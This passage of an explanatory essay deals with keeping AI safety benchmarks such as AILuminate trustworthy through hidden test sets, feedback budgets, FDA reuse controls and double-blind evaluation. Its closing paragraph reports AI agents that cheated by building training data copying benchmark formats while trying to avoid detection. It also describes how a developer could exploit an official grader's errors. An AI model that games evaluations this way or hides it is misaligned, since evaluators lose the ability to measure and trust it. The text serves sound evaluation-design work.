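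The usual response is to let developers examine every failure on an open development set, while a hidden set drawn from the same distribution returns only a few bits of feedback. Examining the open set doesn't use any of the hidden set's budget. Developers can then use the hidden set to test whether a fix also works on prompts they haven't seen, although a shortcut that works on both sets will still pass.

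MLCommons, a nonprofit that produces industry benchmarks, uses this arrangement for its safety benchmark, AILuminate. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that each test has 12,000 prompts.

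MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes two forms of practice. Developers can adjust their models using the full practice set and an open-source grader. They can also run an online practice test, which uses the official benchmark's private grader on a random subset of about half of the full prompt set. They may use these results internally but may not publish them under the MLCommons name. If the online test includes any official prompts, its results count towards the official test's budget.

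*AILuminate* (2025) describes an official test report that grades a system overall and on each of 12 types of hazard. If each of these 13 grades had five possible levels, a report could carry up to 30 bits. With 12,000 official prompts, the margin for the developer's next model would be 3.2 points overall. For a single hazard with 1,000 prompts it would be 11 points, so the hazard grades lose reliability much sooner. MLCommons also says that it aims to give developers a practice test, and notice that it will include their systems, before the official test.

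When the hidden set reveals a failure that the open set doesn't contain, the evaluator has a reason to show the developer some hidden prompts. It shouldn't release only the prompts the model failed, because the model would then score 100% on the rest, whatever its true score. It can instead choose 400 of the 2,000 prompts at random before scoring the model, and release those with all their results. The other 1,600 keep their full budget, and the upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are found rises only from 0.15% to 0.19%. The 400 released prompts would include about eight failures if the model is dishonest 2% of the time, but usually none if the rate is 0.1%.

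The FDA's nonbinding guidance discourages reuse of test data but recommends controls for companies that want to do it:

- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time
- set a small, fixed limit on how many times each case can be used
- keep the data away from developers and report only summary results to them
- log every use of the data, including who used it and the results
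- report performance separately on reused and new cases

The last control can reveal overfitting directly, although the smaller subsets give less precise results. The rules limit how often a company uses each case but not how many bits a summary contains, so exact scores could still reveal a lot. Innolitics' *2022 FDA Guidance* (2022) reports that the FDA has referred to the guidance even for product types it doesn't list.

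### Information that bypasses the score

A feedback budget counts only the evaluator's answers. If test prompts enter a model's training data, the model can learn from them without using any of the budget. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 honesty prompts leak, and a model learns to answer those honestly but still answers 0.2% of other prompts dishonestly. Its chance of showing no failures on the test rises from about 2% to 14%.

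Developers may not know that this has happened. Even companies with policies against training on test data have difficulty keeping it out of their very large datasets (MLCommons, 2026). MLCommons cites BenchRisk, an independent framework that scores how long a benchmark is likely to stay useful. The median score across 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate, which has private prompts and reserves to replace them, scored 75. MLCommons still expects AILuminate to degrade, and plans to retire prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish well between models.

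Evaluators who send prompts to a developer's servers have had to rely on agreements that the developer won't keep them, as ARC Prize does. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical alternative that Google is testing with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons and others. A Gemini model processes the confidential prompts inside a protected computing environment, so Google can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's parameters. Google could still learn about the prompts if the evaluator reported enough scores.

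Access to the official grader creates a different risk, because a developer who can run it many times on their own prompts may discover which wrong answers it accepts. The developer could exploit those errors on every hidden set the grader marks, so replacing the prompts wouldn't help. Checking some of the answers by hand could reveal the problem.

Public descriptions of a test also reveal information about it. Chen and colleagues told their agents which benchmarks they would use. In 10 of the 39 cases of cheating, the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to avoid detection. None of those methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.
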